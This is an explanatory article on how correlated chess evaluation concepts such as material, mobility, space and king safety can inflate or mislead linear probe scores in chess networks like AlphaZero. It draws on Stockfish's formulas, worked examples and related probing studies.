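# Correlated chess concepts as a confound in linear concept probes

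## Chess concepts and the linear probes that look for them

In research on chess-playing neural networks, a concept is a function that assigns a number or a yes/no label to a chess position, such as the difference in piece values between the two sides or whether a king is in check. A linear probe is a linear or logistic regression that predicts a concept from the numbers a network computes while processing the position. Researchers use probes to test whether a network represents ideas that human players use, such as mobility or king safety, even without being taught them. In real games these concepts are correlated, so a probe may predict one accurately by using information about another.

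Mobility, roughly the number of squares that a side's pieces attack, is a simple example. The side with more mobility usually also has more pieces, since each extra rook or knight attacks extra squares. A probe could therefore predict the difference in mobility between the two sides fairly well from a network that counted the pieces exactly but computed nothing about their freedom to move. When a probe predicts this difference well, its success may come from mobility, piece count or both, and the score alone does not show which.

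*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 study from DeepMind and Google Brain published in PNAS in 2022, set the pattern for this kind of work. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed the network inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. For high-level concepts, they used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of an open-source chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety. They chose that version because other writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's at length.

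Later researchers have also used the old version of Stockfish. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses the same concepts and explains the choice by noting that Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation function from 2008 until 2020, when version 12 made a small neural network the main evaluation. The handwritten terms are still useful as readable functions of a position, regardless of how well they measure who is winning.

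### How Stockfish puts numbers on four concepts

Material is the total value of a side's pieces. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and McGrath and colleagues included this count among their concepts. Stockfish 8's material score uses piece values that change as the game goes on, and it also includes terms that depend on the position.

Mobility measures how freely the pieces can move. A knight in the middle of the board attacks eight squares and a knight in the corner attacks two, so the central knight earns its side a higher score. The code in Docs.rs' *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, an open-source engine with much the same list of evaluation terms as Stockfish, shows one way to do the sum. For each knight, bishop, rook and queen, the program counts the attacked squares. It leaves out squares that enemy pawns guard, as well as those that hold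 the side's own king or its blocked and unmoved pawns. It then looks the count up in a table for that type of piece and adds the bonuses together. In pleco's table a knight with no squares at all costs its side 75 points in the middlegame, while a knight with eight squares earns 36. (Those are pleco's constants and need not match Stockfish 8's.)

Space is the room a side has on its own half of the centre. Stockfish 8 counts the squares that are safe for knights and bishops on the four central files (columns), from the second to the fourth rank as seen from that side. In pleco's version, a safe square just behind one of the side's own pawns counts twice. Stockfish then weights the count, and its programmers kept adjusting that weight. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20160902-2204* records a September 2016 change that lowers the space bonus when there are open files, meaning files without pawns. The reasoning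 was that an open file helps a cramped opponent exchange pieces.

King safety is the most complicated of the four. According to McGrath and colleagues, Stockfish 8's score for it depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well the king's own pawns shelter it, and penalties such as one for a king on a side of the board with no pawns left.

Stockfish calculates most of these scores once for White and once for Black, then subtracts Black's from White's, so a positive total favours White. In an excerpt of its middlegame code reproduced by the University of Vermont, the program does this for mobility, space and king safety by evaluating the position, then evaluating it again with the colours swapped. AlphaZero's network always receives the board from the viewpoint of the side to move, so McGrath and colleagues oriented their labels the same way, as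 "mine" and "opponent".

Each score also comes in two versions, one suited to the middlegame and one to the endgame, which the engine blends according to game phase. Game phase is how far the game has progressed, and Stockfish measures it by the pieces remaining. With p for the phase, running from 1 when most pieces are still on the board down to 0 when few are left, the blend is

phased value = p × middlegame value + (1 − p) × endgame value.

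The Chess Programming Wiki calls this method tapered evaluation and lists it as a standard part of chess programs. McGrath and colleagues focused on the blended totals because those are the versions that enter Stockfish's evaluation.

A real printout helps here. zenpawn, in *Stockfish eval output*, posted the engine's table of terms for an ending in which White has a king, a bishop and a pawn against a lone black king. The engine was a version later than Stockfish 7. The totals for the four concepts, White minus Black and in units of about one pawn, were these:

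| Concept | Middlegame total | Endgame total |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 3.11 | 5.01 |
| Space | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mobility | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| King safety | −0.86 | −0.19 |

With a single bishop left, p is 0, as another participant in the thread worked out, so the blended mobility total is 0.29. White leads in mobility only because White has a bishop and Black has no piece that could score. The numbers can look odd as chess judgements. Black's bare king gets the better king safety score, and the terms add up to a large White advantage in a known draw. A separate rule detects the draw and reduces the engine's final evaluation to 0.08. In a queen against rook ending from the same thread, every term in the table is zero because a special routine handles that ending. A probe whose target is "king safety" is predicting the output of a formula like this one, including its odd results.

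### The probe and its scores

A neural network processes a position in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers at one layer for one position are called activations. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and each produces 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 per position.

A probe for a numerical concept multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

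ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and ĉ is the predicted value of the concept. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes the same sum through the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and predicts "yes" if that number is above one half. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the network.

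McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible over N training positions:

(1/N) Σ (ĉₙ − cₙ)² + λ (Σ |wᵢ| + |b|)

The left-hand term is the average squared error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the probe's weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. This helps prevent overfitting, since an unrestrained regression with 16,384 weights can fit accidents of the training positions. A sparse, simple probe is also less able to compute the concept itself from simpler features, so a good score reflects the network more and the probe less. McGrath and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, separately for each regression, based on its results on a validation set.

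For numerical concepts the score is R², the share of a concept's variance that the regression predicts on held-out positions, which are positions that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ (cₘ − ĉₘ)² / Σ (cₘ − c̄)²

The sums run over the held-out positions, and c̄ is the concept's mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. For example, if always predicting the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the probe's error is 0.10, R² is 0.80.

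Yes/no concepts need another measure. McGrath and colleagues gave each of them equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so blind guessing is right half the time, and they rescaled accuracy to make that the zero point. With a for the share of correct answers, the score is

s = 2a − 1.

A probe that classifies 75 per cent of positions correctly scores 0.5. The equal split only sets the guessing baseline at 50 per cent. Positions with a pinned rook may still differ in material, on average, from positions without one.

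### The design of the AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 random games from the ChessBase archive, computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position, and then removed duplicate positions. They used 100,000 positions to train the probe for each numerical concept, and another 30,000 each for validation and the final test. Some yes/no concepts are rare, and the smallest training set for a yes/no concept had 50,363 positions. Besides Stockfish's terms, they used 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They repeated the probing at every layer and at many points in training to chart where in the network, and when, each concept became predictable.

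All the positions came from human play, while AlphaZero had learned from its own games. Using a fixed set of positions made sense because any change in a probe's score then had to come from a change in the network. But the training and test positions also shared whatever relations hold between concepts in human games.

As one of two controls, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which encodes where the pieces stand on the current board and the seven before it, plus details such as castling rights. If this probe does as well as one on a deeper layer, the concept was easy to read from the input, and the deeper probe's score is no evidence that the network computed it. This control catches simple concepts, such as the value of one side's pieces, which a probe can predict from the input alone.

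The other control replaced the concept with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It tests whether the probe has enough free parameters to separate almost any set of points from any other, in which case a good score would mean little. If the set-up fails to predict the random numbers on new positions, its success with a real concept must depend on some regularity in chess positions.

Neither control deals with correlation between concepts. If a network computes the difference in material but not mobility, a mobility probe can still pass both tests. McGrath and colleagues found that the difference in material, unlike one side's count, became predictable only once the network had trained, and more so in deeper layers. A mobility probe that relies on the material difference would therefore do better than the probe on the input, even though the network hasn't computed mobility. It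 would also pass the random-number test. Random numbers are unrelated to anything on the board, so a failure to predict them doesn't show whether the probe predicts mobility through its correlation with material.

Other researchers adopted this method. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applied L1-penalised logistic probes to networks that play smaller variants of chess, for which no database of recorded games exists. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applied them to a network that processes a position as a sequence of tokens, and added a small nonlinear classifier that takes the whole sequence as input.

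### Prediction, representation and use

A high R² on new positions shows that a concept can be predicted from the activations. It does not by itself establish two larger claims that people often infer from it.

If a network represents mobility itself, its activations will still distinguish a mobile army from a hemmed-in one when both consist of the same pieces and the two positions are alike in space and king safety. If the network also uses mobility, then mobility affects the move it prefers or its estimate of who will win. A network can carry information that has no influence on its output, so a researcher has to intervene to show use, for instance by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues stated that probing measures correlation, not causation. They also stated that their conclusions rest on the assumption that a concept counts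 as represented whenever a probe can predict it linearly.

Correlated concepts put this step in doubt. The target concept is the one a probe is trained to predict. A correlate is another concept whose value helps to predict the target in the positions sampled. A confound is a correlate that could produce the probe's score even if the network did not represent the target. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged this possibility for their own probes.

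How seriously a correlate confounds a probe depends on how well it predicts the probed concept and whether the activations encode it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible prediction from material explains 30 per cent of the variance in mobility. Material alone could then account for a mobility probe's R² of 0.25, but for only part of an R² of 0.80. Space or king safety could account for some of the rest. The activations almost certainly encode material.

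A low score is also weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen on whichever square the queen occupies. This information is spread over the board, and a sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured. The probe would then miss some capturable queens and score below 1, even though the network had marked all of them.

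## Why material, mobility, space and king safety vary together

The four concepts are correlated partly because the engine's formulas use the same pieces and squares to compute several of them, and partly because of how people play. Players exchange pieces, use one kind of advantage to win another, and sometimes give up material for an attack.

### Overlap in the formulas

The list of concepts is itself repetitive. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tracks 93 Stockfish 8 concepts in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, all derived from only 13 basic ideas. Nine of these ideas, including mobility, space and king safety, have a score for the player to move, a score for the opponent and the difference between the two, each in middlegame, endgame and blended versions. The other four have only the difference, in the same three versions. So 27 of the concepts are each one listed concept minus another,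 and they can't vary independently of those two concepts in any set of positions.

One of the 13 ideas is the total, which adds up the rest. The Stockfish excerpt that the University of Vermont reproduces is a sum whose first term is material. A probe for the total is therefore partly a probe for material, though how large a part is unclear. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes in a caption that material "dominates the total", and it plots the total a second time without material. But that plot shows how the moves preferred at each layer change the total on average, in 10,000 positions from games between engines, and the caption gives no percentage. Imbalance, another of the 13, compares how many pieces of each type the two sides have, and favors, for example, a side with two bishops over one with a bishop and a knight. Most captures change both material and imbalance.

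The pleco code on Docs.rs shows how mobility, space and king safety overlap, although some of its inputs, such as its constants, may differ from Stockfish 8's. The pleco figures below are worked examples from its formulas, not published measurements.

Mobility is a sum over pieces, so an extra rook adds an entry to the sum. That entry can be negative:

| Squares available to the rook | Middlegame points | Endgame points |
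|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27 | −18 |
| 3 | −10 | 55 |
| 6 | 9 | 112 |
| 10 | 32 | 155 |
| 14 | 58 | 171 |

Almost any extra rook raises mobility a lot in an endgame, but in a crowded middlegame it may add nothing or even lower the score. The starting position is an extreme case. Nearly every piece is stuck behind its own pawns, and each side scores −189 for middlegame mobility. Removing White's dark-squared bishop raises White's score to −117, because it removes the bishop's 48-point penalty and gives the queen one more square, worth 24 points. White then leads by 72 points on mobility despite being a bishop down.

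A little algebra separates the number of pieces from their freedom. Leave out kings and pawns, which pleco's mobility sum ignores. Let n be the average of the two sides' piece counts and d the number of pieces by which White is ahead. Let a be the average of the two sides' mobility scores per piece, and e the amount by which White's score per piece exceeds Black's. Then

mobility difference = n × e + a × d.

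The term n × e measures how freely the pieces can move, and a × d comes from having more pieces. When a is positive, as it usually is once the position opens up, the side with extra pieces gets a higher mobility score even if its pieces are no freer than the opponent's. In the starting position a is −27, so the effect reverses.

Space depends on the number of pieces more directly. Pleco computes each side's middlegame score as

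space = squares × (men − 2 × open files)² / 16.

"Squares" is the number of safe central squares, with those behind a pawn counted twice, and "men" is the number of pieces and pawns the side has left. In the starting position each side has 8 squares and 16 men, which gives 128 points. Without the bishop, White has 15 men and its space score falls to 112, even though it controls the same squares. Removing this one piece lowers material and space and raises mobility. King safety doesn't change, because nothing attacks either king.

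King safety depends on material once an attack begins. Pleco counts the enemy pieces that attack squares around a king and multiplies that count by the sum of their weights, which are 78 for a knight, 56 for a bishop, 45 for a rook and 11 for a queen. A knight and a bishop add 2 × (78 + 56) = 268 points to the king's danger. If a rook joins them, the three pieces add 3 × (78 + 56 + 45) = 537, about twice as much. Pleco then adds other dangers, such as safe checks, and squares the result to get the middlegame penalty. This calculation requires only one attacker if the enemy has a queen, and two otherwise.

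Pleco's king safety score also depends on mobility, because the program adds the attacker's lead in middlegame mobility to the danger. A danger of 1,000 gives a middlegame penalty of 1,000² / 4,096, or 244 points. A mobility lead of 100 for the attacker raises the danger to 1,100 and the penalty to 295. Stockfish 8 may lack this input. An exposed king can also reduce its own side's mobility. When a piece is pinned, meaning that it shields its king from an attack along a line, pleco counts only the squares on that line towards the piece's mobility.

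### Exchanges and game phase

Exchanging queens leaves the material difference unchanged but alters the other three concepts. Each side loses the queen's contribution to mobility and one man from the space formula, and attacks on the kings need more pieces before they count. Suppose White has 10 space squares, Black has 6, each side has 14 men and there are no open files. Pleco gives White a space lead of 49 points. If the players exchange two more pairs of pieces and the space squares stay the same, the lead drops to 36. Blending shrinks it further as the game phase falls, because the endgame score for space is zero in every position, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes for Stockfish 8.

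Effects like these can produce a high correlation between the scores of a single side. For example, suppose half of an invented sample is middlegames, where White's mobility averages 120 and White's space averages 100, and the other half is endgames, where mobility averages 40 and space is always 0. Each score has a standard deviation of 20 within each half, except for endgame space. Even if mobility and space are uncorrelated within each half, their correlation across the whole sample is 0.86. A probe could predict much of the variation in White's space just by distinguishing middlegames from endgames.

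In real games, mobility changes with the phase. Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, counted each player's legal moves through 78 decisive games that ended by move 40. The averages rose as the players brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them.

The effect is weaker for the differences between the sides, which McGrath and colleagues concentrate on. White's lead over Black averages near zero in most phases, so knowing the phase helps little in predicting who is ahead, though it does help in predicting how large the lead is likely to be. In a rook ending the space difference is exactly zero, while in a full middlegame it could be large in either direction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes the related problem that many concepts are zero whenever the relevant pieces are missing, as the bishop terms are in a position without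 bishops, but its averages do not correct for this.

### How one advantage becomes another

Advantages also occur together in games when no formula connects them. A player whose pieces move freely can gather several of them against a target before the opponent can defend it. If the attack wins a knight, that player then leads in both material and mobility. Slater regarded most of what players call combinations as this kind of exchange of one type of advantage for another. In the 78 decisive games, the eventual winners had more legal moves on average, and their lead grew as the game went on.

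Material leads often come late. In the 350 master games that Slater examined, one side had a material advantage by move 20 in only 98. Material was still level in the other 72 per cent, and it cannot correlate with mobility across positions where it is always level. Any correlation between the two in a collection of master games will therefore come largely from later positions, or from games in which a player blundered early.

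*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, records responses to Slater's presentation of these figures in London. Alan Turing accepted that mobility is a useful measure of who stands better in normal play, but doubted that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that sending more shirts to the wash leads to success. Slater replied that a lead in mobility could hardly be a by-product of other strategic advantages, because it usually appears several moves before any of them can be detected.

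Mobility may help a player win material, or the stronger player may tend to acquire both. Either way, the two will be correlated in the recorded games, so which explanation is right makes no difference for a probe.

Stumpers pointed out that in the 1920s, players such as Réti and Alekhine had shown that space and mobility can also be a burden, because the side that has them must maintain them. In Alekhine's Defence, Black moves a knight around the board without gaining mobility. Slater replied that chess has fashions. The correlations in a database will reflect those fashions too, so they may differ between master games from the 1920s and modern ones, or between human games and AlphaZero's self-play games.

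### Compensation

Players sometimes give up material on purpose, to get freer pieces or an attack on the king. This pushes the correlation the other way. In the Danish Gambit (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.c3 dxc3 4.Bc4 cxb2 5.Bxb2), White gives up two pawns and gets both bishops onto open diagonals. One of them attacks the pawn next to Black's king. Applying pleco's middlegame formulas to the position after White's fifth move gives:

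| | White | Black | White's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Mobility | 135 | −40 | 175 |
| Space | 126 | 84 | 42 |

Both sides still have all seven pieces other than the king, so d is zero and so is a × d. The whole mobility lead comes from freedom, at 25 points per piece. A probe that predicted mobility from material alone would get the sign of that lead wrong.

How often this happens depends on the source of the positions. Chess puzzles contain many sacrifices. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* counts a puzzle as involving a sacrifice if the player's material balance drops below its starting value at some point in the winning line. By that measure, sacrifices occur in 26 per cent of the puzzles that Leela's network solves and 57 per cent of those it "forgets", meaning that the right move ranks first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Material and king safety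 may well be related differently in such a collection than in ordinary games.

The effects of conversion and compensation on a correlation can also cancel out. Material and mobility rise together in won endings and move in opposite directions in gambits, so a sample containing both might show almost no overall correlation. A single coefficient for the whole sample would hide both patterns, but a network can easily tell an ending from a gambit.

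### Measured correlations

Slater reported the highest published correlation, an old figure of +0.83 between mobility and control of space, and called the two concepts nearly identical. That seems too strong, because a linear prediction of one from the other would leave 31 per cent of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.31). Slater also gives no sample size for this coefficient.

The correlation between Stockfish's mobility and space terms could be much lower than 0.83, because Slater defined both concepts very differently. Slater measured mobility by the number of legal moves, including pawn and king moves, which Stockfish's mobility term excludes. He measured space by the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player could deny to the opponent for at least one move, while Stockfish's space term covers a side's own half.

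Slater's other statistics show that mobility carries information that material does not. They cover 380 games that reached move 20 with material level. The measure of mobility, M, is White's lead in legal moves on a scale from −1 to +1, and the measure of success is the share of games that White won minus the share that Black won. The points lay close to the line

success = 0.086 + 1.658 × M.

At M = 0.1 this gives 0.25, close to the 0.27 that Slater found for White being a pawn ahead at move 20. Neither side had won material in these games, so material at move 20 cannot explain the relation.

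Mobility was still a poor guide to individual results. Slater scored predictions of wins, draws and losses in error points per hundred games. Random classification scores 89, which is consistent with counting two points for confusing a win with a loss and one for any other mistake. Ranking the games by M reduced the error to 63, and adding the material advantage to M reduced it to 55, so material carried some information about results that mobility did not.

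Chess programmers run into the same dependencies when they tune an engine by adjusting the weights of its evaluation terms. The Chess Programming Wiki advises keeping the terms independent, but notes that this is not always simple and that hidden dependencies can make an evaluation function hard to maintain. It does not give a figure for how strongly the terms are correlated.

There is little evidence on how Stockfish 8's own terms correlate. McGrath and colleagues note that many concepts are entangled, but their discussion gives no correlations between them. The layer-by-layer plots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* show how much each concept changes, but not how the concepts vary together across positions. A researcher could compute all the correlations by running Stockfish 8 on the positions used for a probe, without a neural network. The results would be specific to those positions,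 as the mobility formula shows.

### What the choice of positions can change

A correlation is definitional if it follows from the formulas, and distributional if it depends on which positions are in the sample. In the equation for mobility, the term a × d makes mobility correlate with d by definition. Any correlation between d and e is distributional, because it depends on whether the side with more pieces also has freer ones in the sampled positions. Conversion makes d and e rise together, while piece sacrifices make them move in opposite directions. A researcher can select positions in which d and e are unrelated, but mobility will still depend on d through a × d.

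The size of the correlation depends on the sample, even when the formula stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is 5, a is 30, and d and e are independent. If e has a standard deviation of 10, the freedom term n × e has a standard deviation of 50. In a sample of mostly level positions, where d has a standard deviation of 0.5, the term a × d has a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between d and mobility is 0.29. In a sample with many lopsided positions, where d has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard deviation of a × d rises to 45 and the correlation to 0.67. Selecting near-equal positions therefore weakens the correlation.

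The choice of positions can force the correlation to zero. One way is to pick positions in which the side with more pieces has them badly cramped, so that n × e offsets a × d, but this produces an odd collection of positions. Another is to use only positions with equal piece counts, where d is always zero, but these provide no evidence about what a probe does when one side is a piece ahead. In both cases, the engine's mobility score is still a sum over pieces.

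Selecting positions cannot break an exact identity, such as the one between a concept's total and the scores of the two sides. The rules of chess also link concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. In such a position, making "the opponent can capture the queen" false necessarily makes "the king is in check" true and changes several other concepts. This constraint applies equally to positions composed by a researcher and positions from real games.

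Game phase involves both kinds of correlation. The researcher decides how many endgames to sample, but every one has an endgame space score of zero.

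## How a probe scores well by reading a correlate

A probe for mobility can go wrong in three ways by relying on material. If the network doesn't represent mobility at all, the probe may still score well by reading material, which is a false detection. If the network represents mobility imperfectly, material can supply some of the missing information and inflate the score. Even if the network represents mobility perfectly, the probe's weights may mix the two concepts, so that the direction they define in activation space tilts away from mobility and towards material. The correlations in the chess examples below are invented.

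### False detection

Suppose that a layer's activations carry the material difference and nothing else related to mobility. Put both concepts on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let r be their correlation. The probe can then only predict mobility as w × material, and its average squared error is

error = 1 − 2wr + w².

This is smallest when w = r, where it equals 1 − r². Always predicting the mean gives an error of 1, so the best probe scores

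R² = r².

A correlation of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.36. So does a correlation of −0.6, because the probe can use a negative weight. Slater's old correlation of +0.83 between mobility and control of space would give an R² of 0.69, which many readers would take as good evidence that a network represents mobility.

Activations usually carry more than one correlate. With two, the best score is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

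where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two correlates with the target and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For any number of correlates the formula is R² = rᵀC⁻¹r, where r lists their correlations with the target and C is the matrix of correlations among them. Suppose that mobility correlates at 0.6 with material, 0.5 with space and 0.4 with king safety. Suppose also that material and space correlate at 0.3, and king safety correlates at 0.2 with each of them. A network that computes nothing about mobility would then allow these scores:

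| Concepts in the activations | Best R² for mobility |
|---|---|
| Material | 0.36 |
| Material and space | 0.47 |
| Material, space and king safety | 0.53 |

An extra correlate usually adds less to R² than its own squared correlation with the target, because it partly repeats the others. But some concepts add more. For example, Stockfish's material term counts pawns, while its mobility term ignores them. If the difference in pawns correlates at 0.5 with material and not at all with mobility in some sample, it doesn't help predict mobility by itself. Combined with material, it lets the probe subtract the pawns and keep the pieces, which raises R² from 0.36 to 0.36 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.48. A researcher who looked only for concepts that correlate with mobility would miss the pawn difference.

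A concept can still be confounded with material when its correlation with material across the whole sample is low, because opposite correlations in endings and gambits can cancel out. If endings and gambits make up two otherwise similar halves of a sample, with correlations of +0.6 and −0.6, a linear probe given only the material difference scores zero. But a network's layers are nonlinear, so one of them could contain a number equal to the material difference in endings and its negative in gambits. A linear probe on that number would score 0.36.

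Correlates raise scores even more for yes/no concepts. McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that these scores could be compared with R². If two yes/no concepts are each true in half of the positions and agree in 80 per cent of them, their correlation is 0.6. A probe for one concept that uses only the other is right 80 per cent of the time and scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. For a numerical concept, the same correlation would give an R² of 0.36.

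Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, deliberately produced false detections in text rather than chess. They generated sentences with two yes/no labels, one for containing number words such as "fifteen" and one for being long. They trained a network to detect the number words, using only sentences with the same length label so that its internal representation would contain no information about length. Then they trained probes to predict length from that representation, on samples that varied in how often the two labels agreed.

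When the labels agreed in half of the sentences, neither helped to predict the other, and the probe was right about 50 per cent of the time, as it should be when the representation lacks the concept. The probe's accuracy rose with the agreement rate. The correlation must have caused the increase, because the representation still had no feature for length. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The network learned to predict whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the missing concept was the presence of negation words like "never".

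### Inflated scores

Most chess networks probably represent something about mobility, so inflated scores may be more common than outright false detections. Suppose one activation equals mobility plus random noise with the same variance as mobility. A probe that reads only this activation gets an R² of 0.50. A second activation carries material, which correlates with mobility at 0.6 and is unrelated to the noise. A probe that reads both activations gets an R² of 0.61, by the formula for two correlates with the noisy activation as one of the predictors.

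The additional 0.11 doesn't measure how well the network represents mobility. The scores also aren't additive, because material alone would give 0.36 and much of what it predicts is already in the noisy activation. Partial R² is meant to separate the two contributions by measuring what the activations explain beyond the correlates.

Kumar and colleagues also observed this inflation. When the representation contained the concept, their probe was about 94.5 per cent accurate with uncorrelated labels, and its accuracy rose as the correlation increased. But on examples where the two labels disagreed, the probe did worse as the correlation grew, compared with a probe trained without the correlation, which indicates that it was relying more on the correlate.

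In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used photographs to test how well a probe could score using only correlates. They studied ResNet50, a network trained to classify images, and 148 concepts for objects such as horses, cars and buildings. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 further images without the object that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. For "horse", these might be photographs of empty pastures.

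Next they trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images. Its training data included no picture of a horse labelled as a horse. On test images, half of which contained the object, the second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probes. On McGrath and colleagues' scale for yes/no concepts, those accuracies would be 0.48 and 0.62.

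The two probes also had similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues may somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. They chose the false positives because the first probe gave them high scores, so the procedure itself creates some similarity between the probes. For example, a false positive for "horse" could be a donkey, and the second probe would then learn a good deal about the shape of a horse.

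A separate test avoids this problem by keeping the objects in the test images but replacing the backgrounds with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from about 83 to 55 per cent. Pasting objects onto odd backgrounds may disturb the network itself, but the fall is large enough that the backgrounds probably mattered.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to chess, since neither Kumar and colleagues nor Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed a chess network. The image probes also had only 100 training examples each, and their accuracy on random backgrounds improved with more. McGrath and colleagues trained most of their probes on far larger samples, which makes accidental patterns less of a problem. But if a correlation holds throughout the games, more data doesn't remove it and only lets the probe estimate it more precisely.

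### Tilted probe directions

In the example with the noisy activation, if both activations have a standard deviation of 1, the best probe gives a weight of 0.55 to the noisy reading of mobility and 0.37 to material. This tilts the probe's direction about 34 degrees away from the noisy activation. The tilt shrinks as the noise decreases, and if the network encodes mobility perfectly, a regression without a penalty gives material a weight of exactly zero because the mobility activation alone predicts mobility without error.

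One might expect the same of yes/no concepts, but Kumar and colleagues proved otherwise for a common type of probe. A linear probe for a yes/no concept draws a boundary through the space of activations, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. A maximum-margin probe chooses the boundary whose distance to the nearest example is as large as possible. Their Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions:

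- The network is fixed, and its activations divide cleanly into features for the target and features for the correlate.
- The target's own features are enough for a linear boundary to classify every training example correctly.
- Consider the maximum-margin probe that uses only the target's features, and the examples that lie nearest to its boundary. The correlate's features can also separate the positives from the negatives among these nearest examples.
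- The activations are centred, so the boundary passes through the origin.

Under these conditions, a maximum-margin probe trained on all the features gives some weight to the correlate, even though the target's features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Four positions plotted by two features show why. The target is "White has the more mobile pieces". The horizontal axis is White's lead in mobility and the vertical axis is White's lead in material. White is slightly ahead on both at (1, 1) and slightly behind on both at (−1, −1). At (3, −1) White is far ahead in mobility but behind in material, and at (−3, 1) White is far behind in mobility but ahead in material.

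The vertical axis is a boundary that separates the four positions perfectly using only mobility. The nearest positions, the two with small leads, are at a distance of 1 from it. Rotating the boundary by 45 degrees gives mobility and material equal weight. The rotated boundary still classifies all four positions correctly, but each is now 1.41 away from it, so the rotated probe is the maximum-margin one.

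In this example, the side with more material is the more mobile side in only two of the four positions, so material has no overall correlation with the label. The probe still gives material weight because it agrees with the label in the two close cases. The lemma requires only that agreement, and a researcher who checks only the correlation across the whole sample could miss it.

The proof uses the same rotation. Suppose one of the nearest examples lies at distance d from the original boundary, and the correlate places it a distance h further on the correct side. After a rotation by a small angle θ, its distance is

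d cos θ + h sin θ.

The cosine reduces the distance in proportion to θ², while the sine increases it in proportion to θ, so a small enough rotation always increases the distance. The rotation may bring other examples closer to the boundary, but these start further away, so a small enough rotation does not make them the nearest. Kumar and colleagues also proved a converse, that when the target has only one feature, the probe uses the correlate only if the third assumption holds. They apply the lemma mainly to methods for removing a concept from a network, which can damage the wrong features if the probe guiding them is tilted.

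The result applies at least approximately to logistic regression when a linear boundary can separate the training examples and the probe trains for long enough without a penalty. McGrath and colleagues' probes don't meet these conditions. Mobility, space and king safety are numerical concepts, and even the probes for yes/no concepts minimise a squared error plus an L1 penalty. The lemma also shows only that the correlate's weight is not zero, so the weight could be tiny.

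An L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, can also bias a probe toward features with a large spread. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) analyse this penalty in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A feature with a large spread needs a smaller weight than one with a small spread to change the prediction by the same amount, so using it adds less to the penalty.

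Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which a reliable feature tracked the label closely, while a misleading feature, five times as large, agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. They also included many noise features. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the misleading feature and used the noise to fit the examples where that feature was wrong. They then tried whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. As long as there were fewer noise features than examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on test data where the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. A mobility probe would be at similar risk if material accounts for much more of the variation in a layer than mobility does.

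The L1 penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes favours large features for the same reason. It also penalises information spread over many activations. Suppose the network stores mobility as 64 independent, equally variable contributions, one for each square, and stores material in a single activation. Mobility is the sum of these contributions, so a probe could predict it perfectly by giving each a weight of 1. But those weights add 64λ to the penalty, while a weight of 1 on material adds only λ.

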